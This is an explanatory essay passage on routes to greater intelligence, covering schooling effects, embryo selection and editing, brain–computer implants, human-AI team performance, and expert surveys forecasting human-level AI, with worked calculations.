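There is better evidence that school raises intelligence than that any drug or brain-training game does. Children who stay in school longer tend to have higher IQs, but this is partly because brighter children choose to stay. To isolate the effect of schooling, researchers study cases where something other than ability decided how long a child attended. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *One Year of School Comes With an IQ Bump, Meta-Analysis Shows*, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 datasets and found that an extra year raised IQ by 1 to 5 points.

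The size of the gain depends on which year is added. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* reports the estimates separately:

| Extra year | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Starting school a year earlier | 5.23 |
| A further year of basic schooling | 2.06 |
| A further year of higher education | 1.20 |

The estimate for starting earlier relies on school-entry cut-off dates. If two children are born a few weeks apart but on opposite sides of the cut-off, one will have had a full year more of school at almost the same age. The estimate for basic schooling draws partly on reforms that forced pupils to stay on. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, with local areas making the change at different times. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes research that compared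 the later military test scores of more than 100,000 men from these areas. Each additional year of schooling had raised their IQ by an average of 3.7 points.

The figure for higher education is less certain because nobody assigns students to university at random. Researchers instead compare people who had similar test scores before some of them went. But a single test measures ability imperfectly. If two teenagers both score 110 and only one goes to university, that one was probably a little more able than the score indicated, so some of the apparent gain may have existed before university.

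It is also unclear how much of the benefit is to general intelligence. Ritchie and colleagues studied a group of Scots who had taken a test at age 11 and took others in old age, and found that education was linked to particular skills rather than to the general ability that the tests measure in common. Better skills are still useful, and schooling is an ordinary, safe intervention that can raise scores by several points. But rich countries already have most of this benefit, because most of their children attend school for 12 years or more and the later years bring the smallest gains.

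### How embryo selection works

In in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs in a laboratory and usually transfers one embryo to the womb. Embryo selection for intelligence adds a genetic prediction:

1. Researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their results on cognitive tests, or with how long they stayed in education. They estimate how much each common genetic variant raises or lowers the result. Almost every effect is tiny.
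2. The clinic takes a few cells from each embryo, and a laboratory reads their DNA.
3. The laboratory adds up the estimated effects of all the variants each embryo carries. The total is its polygenic score.
4. The parents choose the embryo with the highest score.

The average gain, compared with picking one of the couple's embryos at random, is approximately

gain = E[max of n] × 15 × √(R²/2)

Here n is the number of embryos, and R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts. E[max of n] is the average of the largest of n random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For ten draws it is about 1.54.

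The division by two accounts for the embryos being siblings. In a whole population, the predicted scores have a standard deviation of 15 × √R² points. About half of the genetic variation behind those scores is between families, and the other half is among children of the same parents, because each child inherits a different random half of each parent's genes. Parents choose only among their own embryos, so they can select only on the variation within their family.

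If the score predicts 5% of the variation, the gain from ten embryos is 1.54 × 15 × √0.025, or about 3.6 points. If it predicts 50%, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.25, or about 11.5 points, the figure Shulman and Bostrom gave in 2014.

| Embryos | R² = 0.05 | R² = 0.10 | R² = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 18.8 |

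Going from 10 to 100 embryos raises the gain by only 63%, whereas a tenfold increase in R² would more than triple it. But R² has a ceiling. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, estimated from studies up to 2017 that common variants account for at least 33% of the variation in measured intelligence. A perfect score based on those variants would give about 9 points with ten embryos. To reach 50%, researchers would probably need to measure intelligence more accurately and include rare variants too.

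These figures also assume that the chosen embryo becomes a child, and many transfers fail. If each transfer has a 50% chance of leading to a birth, and the parents try embryos in order of predicted score until one succeeds, the gain from ten embryos at an R² of 0.05 falls from 3.6 points to about 2.7. Many couples, especially older ones, also have far fewer than ten healthy embryos.

### Why scores predict less among siblings and across ancestries

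A polygenic score can predict a child's IQ partly because it reflects the home the child grows up in. Parents with certain variants may read more to their children or live near better schools, and their children tend to inherit the same variants. In a study of Icelandic families published in 2018, Augustine Kong and colleagues looked at the half of each parent's genes that a child had not inherited. Those genes could not have affected the child's brain directly, yet they predicted how much education the child would get, with an effect about 30% as large as that of the inherited genes.

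Embryos from the same couple would grow up in the same home, so the part of a genetic score's accuracy that comes from the home environment doesn't help parents choose between them. If a score had an R² of 0.05 in the population, but only half of that came from the child's own genes, the gain from selecting among ten embryos would fall from 3.6 IQ points to 2.6.

Scores are also less accurate outside the population in which researchers developed them, and most participants in genetic studies have had European ancestry. A score mostly uses markers, which are variants that tend to be inherited along with the ones that affect the trait. Populations differ in which markers are inherited with which causal variants, and in how common each variant is. In 2019, Alicia Martin and colleagues examined scores for 17 physical and medical traits and found that those developed in Europeans were on average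 78% less accurate in people of African ancestry. If the same were true of IQ, a gain of 3.6 points would fall to about 1.7.

### What companies offer

In 2019, Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues published the best-known academic estimate of how much embryo selection could raise IQ. Using theory, simulated embryos and real families, they calculated an average gain of about 2.5 points with the genetic scores then available. They also studied height, which genetic scores predict much better than IQ, in 28 large families whose children had grown up. The child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only seven of the families.

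Companies have since claimed larger gains. The *Guardian* reported in October 2024 that Heliospect Genomics was offering to test 100 embryos for up to $50,000 and suggesting gains of more than six IQ points. Such a claim can't be judged without knowing the number of embryos. By the formula above, a gain of six points from ten embryos requires an R² of about 0.135, but an R² of 0.05 is enough with 100 embryos, which few couples could produce.

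In 2025 two more American companies, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, began selling embryo tests that included predictions of intelligence. Nucleus charged about $6,000 and Herasight up to $50,000. Later that year Nucleus advertised in the New York subway that IQ is 50% genetic. That is a reasonable estimate of heritability, the share of the differences in IQ between people that is due to genes. But parents can select only for the share that these tests can predict, which is far smaller.

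Carmi, who does not sell such tests, told the *Wall Street Journal* in August 2025 that current scores explained about 5 to 10% of the differences in cognitive ability and that parents might gain three or four points. That gain matches the formula's result for five to ten embryos. It is larger than his group calculated in 2019 but well below Heliospect's figure, and it would be smaller for families without European ancestry.

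Parents can't check the result themselves, because nobody knows how their other embryos would have turned out. Independent researchers can test a polygenic score on pairs of adult siblings by counting how often the sibling with the higher score also has the higher IQ. If siblings' IQs have a correlation of 0.45, a score with an R² of 0.05 would correctly identify the sibling with the higher IQ about 57% of the time, and one with an R² of 0.10 about 60%. Even a score with an R² of 0.50 would be wrong for about one pair in four. A company that wanted to prove its claim could publish this figure for families whose data wasn't used to build its score, and let outsiders repeat the test.

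No federal law in the United States stops parents from selecting embryos for intelligence. British law lets clinics test embryos only for serious medical conditions, though in 2025 some patients obtained their embryos' genetic data from a clinic and sent it to an American company to have the embryos ranked.

### Editing an embryo's genes

Selection can only choose among the gene combinations that two parents happen to produce. Gene editing could in principle create better ones. The usual tool, CRISPR, cuts DNA at a chosen sequence, and the cell may change that sequence when it repairs the cut. Newer versions replace single letters without cutting both strands.

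Intelligence is a poor target for gene editing because so many variants influence it. If each edit raised IQ by 0.2 points, a generous figure for a typical common variant, a gain of ten points would take 50 edits. If each edit had a 99% chance of working without damage, all 50 would succeed only about 60% of the time. At 95% per edit, the chance would be about 8%. Editors would also have to know which variants cause the difference. A marker that is usually inherited with the causal variant is good enough for choosing an embryo, but editing the marker would have no effect on intelligence.

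Experiments on embryos have gone badly even with a single edit. In 2020, researchers at Columbia University reported that when they used CRISPR to try to repair a mutation that causes blindness, many of the embryos lost part or all of a chromosome. If the editing continues after the first cell divides, an embryo can also become a mosaic, in which some cells have the change and others don't, and a clinic that tests only a few cells could easily miss this.

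Editing a gene may also have more than one effect. Bostrom and colleagues describe the ε4 gene variant, which raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but seems to protect children against diarrhoea and may help the nervous system develop. Removing it to lower the risk of Alzheimer's might therefore harm a child's brain. Researchers know far less about the side effects of the thousands of variants linked to intelligence.

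In the first known attempt to make gene-edited babies, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited embryos to make them resistant to HIV, not to raise their intelligence. He announced the birth of twin girls in 2018. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that gives this resistance, and the girls' cells appeared to carry a mixture of changes. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

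A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that at least 70 countries prohibited such pregnancies and none expressly allowed them. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to attempt them. Some investors expect the rules to change. In 2025 the American company Preventive announced that it had raised $30 million to study embryo editing, but its stated aim was to prevent inherited disease.

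Animal breeders have already made dozens of edits at once. In 2024, surgeons in Boston gave a patient a kidney from a pig with 69 genetic changes. Most of those changes disabled copies of the same viral sequence, which is easier than altering many different genes. The company that bred the pig edited cells in a dish, picked out the ones that had turned out well, and cloned them, rather than editing embryos directly. No country would permit this in people, but clinics could follow a similar procedure without cloning if they could turn cells in a dish into eggs and sperm.

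### Eggs and sperm from ordinary cells

In vitro gametogenesis, which means making eggs and sperm from other cells in a laboratory, could help parents select embryos for intelligence, because the supply of eggs limits how many embryos they can choose from. Japanese researchers have produced healthy mice from eggs grown from skin cells. In 2023, a team led by Katsuhiko Hayashi made eggs from the cells of male mice, but only seven pups were born from 630 embryos.

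Human cells have proved harder. In September 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported making 82 eggs containing DNA from skin cells. They put the nucleus of a skin cell into a donated egg and made the egg discard about half of its chromosomes, as a normal egg does. After fertilisation, about 9% of the eggs developed for six days, and all of those had abnormal chromosomes. This method would help some infertile couples, but it would not give anyone hundreds of embryos, because each attempt uses a donated egg. Growing eggs entirely from stem cells might produce that many.

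Even with a supply of hundreds of eggs, choosing among 100 embryos instead of ten would raise the gain only from 3.6 points to about 6, as the table above shows, if scores did not improve. Much larger gains would require repeated selection. A laboratory would choose the best embryos, turn their cells into new eggs and sperm, combine these, and choose again. Each round might take months, compared with about 25 years for a human generation. Five rounds would add 18 points if each added 3.6, or more than 57 if each added 11.5.

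The real gain would probably be smaller. Each round of selection uses up some of the useful variation, and the shuffling of genes gradually separates the markers from the variants they track. After enough rounds, the embryos would carry combinations of genes that no living person has, and nobody could tell from existing people whether those combinations were healthy. The evolutionary optimality challenge is a much bigger worry here than for a couple choosing among ten ordinary embryos.

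### Waiting for a generation

Even a perfect method applied to embryos would work slowly. A child conceived in 2027 would be about 25 in 2053 and might begin original research around then. Doctors would also need to follow the first children for at least ten years to learn whether they were healthy and more intelligent, and longer to detect problems that appear in middle age. An AI company, by contrast, can run an experiment and use the result to design a better one within a week.

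Few people would benefit at first. About one American birth in 40 results from IVF. If embryo selection raised the IQ of every one of those children by 3.6 points, the average IQ of all American children born that year would rise by less than a tenth of a point. The effect on the number of people with very high IQs would be more noticeable. Among the selected children, a rise of 3.6 points would roughly double the share with IQs above 145, from 1.3 to 2.9 per thousand, and a rise of 11.5 points would increase it more than ninefold.

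Editing the brains of adults would avoid the wait for edited embryos to grow up, but it is harder than editing an embryo. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare liver disease using a gene editor designed for his particular mutation. The liver readily takes up such treatments from the blood, but the brain does not, and an editor would have to reach billions of brain cells. Many variants linked to intelligence probably act while the brain is forming, so changing them in an adult might have no effect even if every edit succeeded.

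## Implants, AI assistants and whether augmentation is the easier route

Embryo selection takes decades to produce results, but connecting adults to machines could work much sooner. A surgeon can implant electrodes in an adult's brain in a single operation, and anyone with a phone can start using an AI assistant the same day.

### How an implant turns brain activity into words

A brain–computer interface records the activity of neurons and converts it into commands for a computer. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe one that a paralysed man, whom they call T15, used for nearly two years. He has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and his speech is severely slurred. Surgeons placed four grids of 64 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech movements.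 The system works like this:

1. T15 tries to say a sentence. His muscles barely respond, but the neurons that would normally direct them still fire.
2. The 256 electrodes pick up this activity, and wires carry it out through his skull to computers on a cart.
3. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates how likely it is that he is attempting each of the sounds of English.
4. A language model finds the most likely sequence of words, using a vocabulary of more than 125,000.
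5. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic version of his old voice can read them out.

The implant therefore detects attempts to move, not thoughts in general. T15 also moves a cursor by imagining hand movements.

He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researchers present, and kept a full-time job. In everyday use he averaged 56 words a minute. When Card and colleagues asked him to repeat sentences from a screen, he reached about 31 words a minute if he tried to speak aloud, and the system got more than 99% of the words right. When he only mouthed the words, he reached about 50 words a minute with 96.5% accuracy. Daily life was harder, and he rated 53% of his 183,060 sentences as exactly right at the first attempt and corrected another 13% himself.

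*Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a 2025 review, gives speeds of 36 words a minute for typing on a smartphone and 160 for conversation, so T15 is faster than a typical person typing on a phone but about a third as fast as someone talking. The fastest result in the review was 78 words a minute, with a vocabulary of only 1,024 words.

Results in other languages are similar. Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026) reports that a woman with ALS reached about 80 characters a minute with over 95% accuracy, and 110 with over 90% accuracy when she spoke silently. Ordinary Mandarin conversation runs at well over 200 characters a minute. Text also loses the speaker's tone of voice, so some researchers now turn brain signals directly into sound. According to The Straits Times'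 *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026), this let a trained singer who had lost her voice to ALS sing a scale.

### Electrodes and patients

The implant made by Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, has 1,024 electrodes, four times as many as T15 has. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how a surgeon removed a circle of skull from the first patient, Noland Arbaugh, in January 2024. A robot then sewed fine threads containing the electrodes into the part of his brain that controls movement. The device sends its signals wirelessly, so no wires pass through the skin. Paradromics (2026), a competitor, announced in September that its first participant had spoken in real time through a fully implanted device.

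Adding electrodes is difficult because every thread pushed into the brain displaces tissue, according to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). The patent describes an alternative in which technicians grow neurons outside the body and lay them on the brain's surface, where they grow inwards and make their own connections. However, the patent only describes the method and does not show that it works in people.

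The number of patients is still small. Musk said in January 2025 that three people had Neuralink implants and that he planned 20 to 30 more that year (Fortune, *Musk says Neuralink implanted third patient with brain device*, 2025). A year later the total was 21, including seven patients operated on in London between October and December, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. The latest count was 26 in June 2026, according to a post on X cited in Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* (2026).

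### Restoring an ability and raising one

All these people had lost an ability that most people have. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists studies for people with paralysis, severe speech impairment or loss of vision, and none for healthy volunteers. No published result shows an implant raising a healthy person's intellectual ability.

Communication speed is one reason. In 1993 Vinge wrote that a direct link carrying even 100 bits a second would be of great use to stroke victims. T15's implant is useful at a much lower rate. Choosing one of 125,000 equally likely words conveys log₂(125,000), or about 17 bits, so at 56 words a minute he conveys at most

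56 × 17 / 60 ≈ 16 bits per second

The real figure is lower, because some words are much more likely than others. Ordinary conversation conveys 45 bits a second by the same generous measure. A healthy person who used T15's implant instead of speaking would communicate about two-thirds more slowly, and would need surgery to open the skull.

Faster output would not make anyone more intelligent, since people usually pause to think. Vinge's more ambitious idea was to send information into the brain. He guessed that a link to the optic nerve could carry about a million bits a second, but thought it would need an enormous network of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a new pathway rather than using an existing one would be harder still. He suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might learn to use the connection as they grew.

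The closest thing to an intellectual improvement was seen in people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. In 2018 Youssef Ezzyat, Michael Kahana and colleagues reported that they could predict from a patient's brain activity when the patient was about to fail to memorise a word. Stimulating the brain at those moments improved later recall by about 15%. But epilepsy often damages memory, so the stimulation may have partly restored an ability the patients had lost.

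### Augmentation without surgery

The older idea of augmentation is to give people better tools rather than alter their brains. In 1957 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think. He might spend hours putting data into comparable form and then see the answer in seconds. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he proposed that computers should do the preparation while people set the goals and judged the results.

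Licklider didn't expect the partnership to last for ever. He thought machines might eventually do most thinking alone, but until then people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. He roughly estimated that this period would last 15 years, but added that it might be 10 or 500.

In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart argued that a person's ability to solve problems depends on a whole system of language, tools, methods and training, so improving any part can improve the rest. To show that tools affect thinking, he asked people to write with a pencil tied to a brick, which made writing so hard that they would be unlikely to redraft an argument several times. In 1968 his team demonstrated a mouse, linked documents and shared on-screen editing, all of which are now common in offices.

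If tools count as augmentation, it succeeded long ago. A person with a spreadsheet can solve problems that the same person couldn't solve with a pencil. It is still uncertain whether people with tools will keep outperforming the tools alone. Chess was the first field in which this became clear.

### Chess teams and their lost edge

Vinge had suggested letting teams of people and computers into chess tournaments, to encourage research on augmentation just as computer chess had encouraged research on AI. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating teams that included grandmasters. Cramton and Stephen were better at running several chess programs and deciding which to trust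 when the programs disagreed.

Human-computer chess teams kept an edge over computers alone for a decade or two after machines overtook the world champion. They lost it during the 2010s, as programs became so strong that when a person overruled one, the person was usually wrong. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs and take days over each move, almost every game between leading players now ends in a draw.

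### What trials of human-AI teams have found

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT combined 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. Where people were better than the AI, teams tended to beat both. In a test of classifying photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, so the percentages are out of date, but the pattern matches what happened in chess.

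Early workplace trials found that AI helped beginners most. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites a gain of about 14 to 15% for customer-support staff, and 34% for novices. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises a trial with 4,867 software developers that found an average gain of 26%, but little or none for senior developers who knew their code well.

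In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 experienced developers to work on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to save 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the follow-up, which began in August 2025. Ten developers from the original group now took about 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took about 4% less. Neither result rules out a small slowdown. The true benefit was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back certain tasks in case they had to do them without AI. METR (2026) quotes one who avoided tasks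 that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

Self-reports are easier to collect but less reliable. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early that year, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the same people put the gain in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for jobs that were not worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard that nobody needs. Both figures may be too high, since the developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their speedup by about 40 percentage points.

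Finished work also provides some evidence. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes to the public code of OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, up to June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. However, AI models estimated those times, and a large amount of code is not always valuable.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of selective participants by giving everyone the same job, speeding up a program that trains a model. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Teams evidently work faster with better assistants, but this figure compares one assistant with another, so it does not measure what the people contributed.

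### When the person still adds something

Suppose an AI system answers a question correctly with probability p, and a person checks its answer. The person corrects a share c of its mistakes but spoils a share s of its correct answers. The team's accuracy then differs from the AI's by

c(1 − p) − sp

A person who checks a system's answers can start to do more harm than good as the system improves, even if the person's skill stays the same. Suppose the person corrects 30% of the system's errors but spoils 10% of its correct answers. If the system is right 60% of the time, the person adds 12 percentage points and loses 6, so the team is right 66% of the time. If the system is right 95% of the time, the person adds 1.5 points and loses 9.5, so the team's accuracy falls to 87%. To improve on the 95% system, the person would have to spoil fewer than 1.6% of its correct answers.

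The formula assumes the AI already has a question to answer. People can still add a lot by choosing the question, and models are still worse at picking research problems than at designing experiments. A person may also know things the system can't access, such as what a customer said on the phone.

Relying on AI may make people worse at checking it. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic reported a trial in which 52 programmers, most of them junior, learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those who had an AI assistant finished only slightly sooner and averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Experts may lose skills too. A 2025 study of Polish doctors found that after their clinics introduced AI for detecting growths in the bowel, the doctors found growths in 22% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28%. The study did not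 assign doctors at random, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. If the effect is real, c shrinks just as mistakes become rarer and harder to spot.

An employer could measure what people add to an AI system's work by taking projects the system can attempt alone and removing people from a random half of them. If outsiders who did not know which projects had involved people rated the results equally good, the people would be using the system without improving its results.

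### Vinge and Yudkowsky on the easier route

In 1993 Vinge called augmentation "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than AI alone. He reasoned that the hardest problems have already been solved in people, because they have general intelligence. He thought building on that ought to be easier than working out what people are and then building a machine that matches them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, took the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He argued that the brain did not evolve to be modified. It has no manual and no built-in place to attach new parts, and its existing parts depend on one another in ways that nobody fully understands. Anyone who knew enough to upgrade it substantially would probably know enough to build an intelligence from scratch in a material that is easier to work with.

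The record since then favours Yudkowsky's conclusion, but not entirely for the reason he gave. Developers built systems that prove theorems without first working out how intelligence operates. They trained networks on an enormous amount of human writing and still understand the resulting systems poorly. Vinge was right that people had already solved the hardest problems, but machine builders could use those solutions too, because people had written so much down. Implant makers have to work with the brain itself, which is much harder to read than text.

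Experiments on machines are also faster. An AI company can change a model, test it and try again within days, whereas Neuralink took about 29 months to get from its first patient to its 26th. The fastest improvements to T15's implant came from software. Card and colleagues replaced the decoding software, and accuracy rose with the same electrodes. Machine research may also be accelerating. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises an estimate by METR that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. Depending on the analysis, the speedup could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

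A successful AI model can be running on thousands of computers within an hour, whereas implants have to be fitted one person at a time. Their software doesn't transfer easily between patients either. Duke University School of Medicine's *A new path for brain-to-speech tech* describes the need to collect data from each patient separately as a major barrier. Musk promised "high-volume" production for 2026, but the head of a rival company told The Debrief that this realistically meant hundreds of implants a year, moving towards the low thousands. A software company can gain that many users in a morning, so implants would spread far more slowly than software.

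Ethical constraints also slow augmentation. Brain surgery can cause bleeding and infection, which is a reasonable risk for someone who can't speak but hard to justify for someone who wants to think a little faster. Regulators therefore approve trials on patients, but researchers learn little from them about how far a healthy brain could improve. Vinge's proposal to wire up a developing brain would be ethically unacceptable in people. AI development also raises serious safety questions, but developers can discard many failed models without injuring anyone.

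These differences apply much more to surgical and genetic augmentation than to tools. Vinge's idea of augmentation included networks and better software, and people who work with AI can do more every time the models improve. In that sense, augmentation has advanced as fast as machine intelligence, because both come largely from the same advances. But AI does a growing share of the work, which is not what Vinge meant by building up from within ourselves.

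### Harder, or less tried?

Far more money has gone into machine intelligence than into augmentation. Neuralink raised $650 million in June 2025, a large sum for its field, but Nvidia invested about $30 billion in OpenAI the following February. Preventive, the embryo-editing company, had about $30 million. One could argue that augmentation lags mainly because it has received so little funding.

This explanation fits some methods better than others. Researchers have tested stimulants and brain training in hundreds of studies and found small effects or none, so more money for the same methods would probably achieve little. Nobody has made a comparable effort to raise healthy people's intelligence with implants, so the lack of success so far is weak evidence that it can't be done.

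Investment also follows results. Three researchers built the network that succeeded on ImageNet in 2012, and they trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. The billions came after cheap experiments had shown that bigger networks worked better. Augmentation has not had a similar early success, partly because its experiments are expensive and slow, so the shortage of money is partly a result of the difficulty. Thirty billion dollars would pay for far better electrodes and many more surgeons, but each volunteer would still need an operation, time to heal and years of follow-up before anyone knew whether the implant was safe enough to put into a healthy person.

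## How likely forecasters think failure is

Forecasters usually give a median date for human-level machine intelligence, the date by which they think success is as likely as not. This date doesn't show how likely they think it is that nobody ever succeeds. A complete forecast gives the probability of success by each year. These probabilities rise over time and then level off, and the gap between that level and 100% is the chance of permanent failure.

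Two forecasters can give the same median date for success but disagree about the chance of permanent failure. Suppose Ann and Ben both give a 50% chance of success by 2050. Ann is sure that researchers will succeed eventually, so she puts the chance of permanent failure at zero. Ben thinks that if researchers haven't succeeded by 2050, they probably never will, and he puts the chance of permanent failure at 40%. Someone who gives only a 45% chance that researchers will ever succeed has no median date, so a survey that asks only for a date can't record that view.

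### Twenty tenfold steps

A simple calculation shows how a forecast can include failure. Suppose someone thinks only that the effort the goal requires lies somewhere in a range of 20 steps, each ten times as large as the one before. They spread their belief evenly, so each step has a 1 in 20 chance of being the one that brings success. If researchers then complete five steps without success, the other 15 are still equally likely, so the next has a 1 in 15 chance, or 6.7%. After k failures in a range of N steps, the next step's chance of success is 1/(N − k).

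If people only ever have the resources for eight more steps, the chance of success is 8/15, or 53%, and the chance that the goal is prohibitively difficult is 47%.

The forecaster could also have set aside 20% at the start for the possibility that no amount of effort is enough, leaving each step with a 4% chance. After five failures, 80 percentage points remain, so the next step has a chance of 4/80, or 5%, and the chance that the goal is impossible rises only slightly, from 20% to 25%. The eight steps that resources allow now have a combined chance of 40%. Because this is below 50%, the forecaster has no median date.

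So far the calculation treats each step as a plain failure, but machines can succeed at part of the job. Suppose one model learns to do many kinds of task. The forecaster thinks this had an 80% chance of happening if the goal is within the next three steps, and a 20% chance if it is further away. Leaving impossibility aside, the next three steps had a 3/15, or 20%, chance of containing the goal. The new chance is

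(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%

The next step alone now has a 1 in 6 chance. But someone who thinks the partial success had a 60% chance even if the goal was distant would raise the 20% only to 25%. Much of the dispute about what AI's achievements mean is over how likely they would be if the goal were still distant.

The result also depends heavily on the range. The table assumes five failed steps in every row, and the last column uses the forecaster's original 80% and 20%.

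| Steps in the whole range | Chance of success at the next step | Within the next three | Within the next three, after the partial success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 60% | 86% |
| 20 | 6.7% | 20% | 50% |
| 50 | 2.2% | 6.7% | 22% |

We can't tell from the arithmetic which row is right. One could set the top of the range at the compute needed to rerun evolution, roughly 15 to 25 tenfold steps beyond a training run of about 10²⁷ FLOP, but a less wasteful method would make the range much shorter. The steps also don't translate directly into dates, because researchers may complete one in two years while budgets are growing quickly and then need decades for the next.

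### Surveys that allowed the answer "never"

Few surveys let people answer that the goal will never be reached, but one described in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) did. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked people when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", assuming science continued without major disruption. For each probability, people could name a year or tick "never".

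Of the 170 respondents, two thought the probability of success would never reach 10%, seven thought it would never reach 50%, and 28 thought it would never reach 90%. So about one in six thought there was more than a 10% chance of permanent failure, but only about one in 25 thought failure more likely than success. Many respondents had an interest in the goal, since 72 of them had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence.

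Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages, so their median year for a 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, 2075, covers only people who named a year. If the 28 "never" answers count as later than any date, the median moves to about the 60th percentile of the years people named.

Some answers were also hard to reconcile. When asked which research approaches might contribute most, 17.8% of respondents (about 30 people) ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". But only seven people ticked "never" when asked when the chance would reach 50%, so most of the 30 did not.

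Respondents to an earlier poll, which Müller and Bostrom reproduce, were far more pessimistic. In 2006, at a conference marking fifty years of AI research, 123 people answered a question about when machines would be able to simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". Of these, 41% chose "never" and another 41% chose more than 50 years. The wording of the question may explain much of the difference from the later survey. Someone who believed that machines would do most jobs but never have emotions or a sense of humour could have answered "never" in 2006 and "2040" in the later survey without changing their mind.

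Leaving out "never" as an answer can distort survey results. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI will ever have experiences, notes that people who had to name a year may have given dates that were too early. The large 2023 AI Impacts survey asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation. In the raw answers, which Adamczewski (2024) lists in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, the median was 70 years but the mean was 784,000. A few people had evidently entered enormous numbers, perhaps because they meant "never".

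The survey's organisers then fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's answers, which further hid such doubts. This curve always approaches 100% over time, so the analysis treated every doubter as expecting eventual success.

Adamczewski recommends reporting two points on the probability curve and the spread of opinion instead of a median year. By his method, which combines the questions about tasks and occupations, the typical expert gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. But a quarter of experts gave less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. For occupations alone, opinion about 2100 fell into two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, so an average describes hardly anyone's view. Those figures are only a rough guide, because they come from extending the fitted curves well past the 50 years that people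 were asked about.

### Hanson's question about the distance covered

Robin Hanson, the economist who modelled the hard steps in evolution, distrusts direct questions about when human-level AI will arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks people are consistently overconfident about things that are abstract and far away. Hanson worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, and in 2012 he began asking experts about progress they had seen for themselves. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he describes asking them how far their own field had come in the last twenty years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. He asked them to judge the field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, so that they would not just pick the areas that had done well.

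Most answers were 10% or less. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy and Aaron Dollar said less than 1% for robots grasping objects, but Claire Cardie said 20% for language. In one field, solving puzzles with many constraints, experts said machines had passed people long before.

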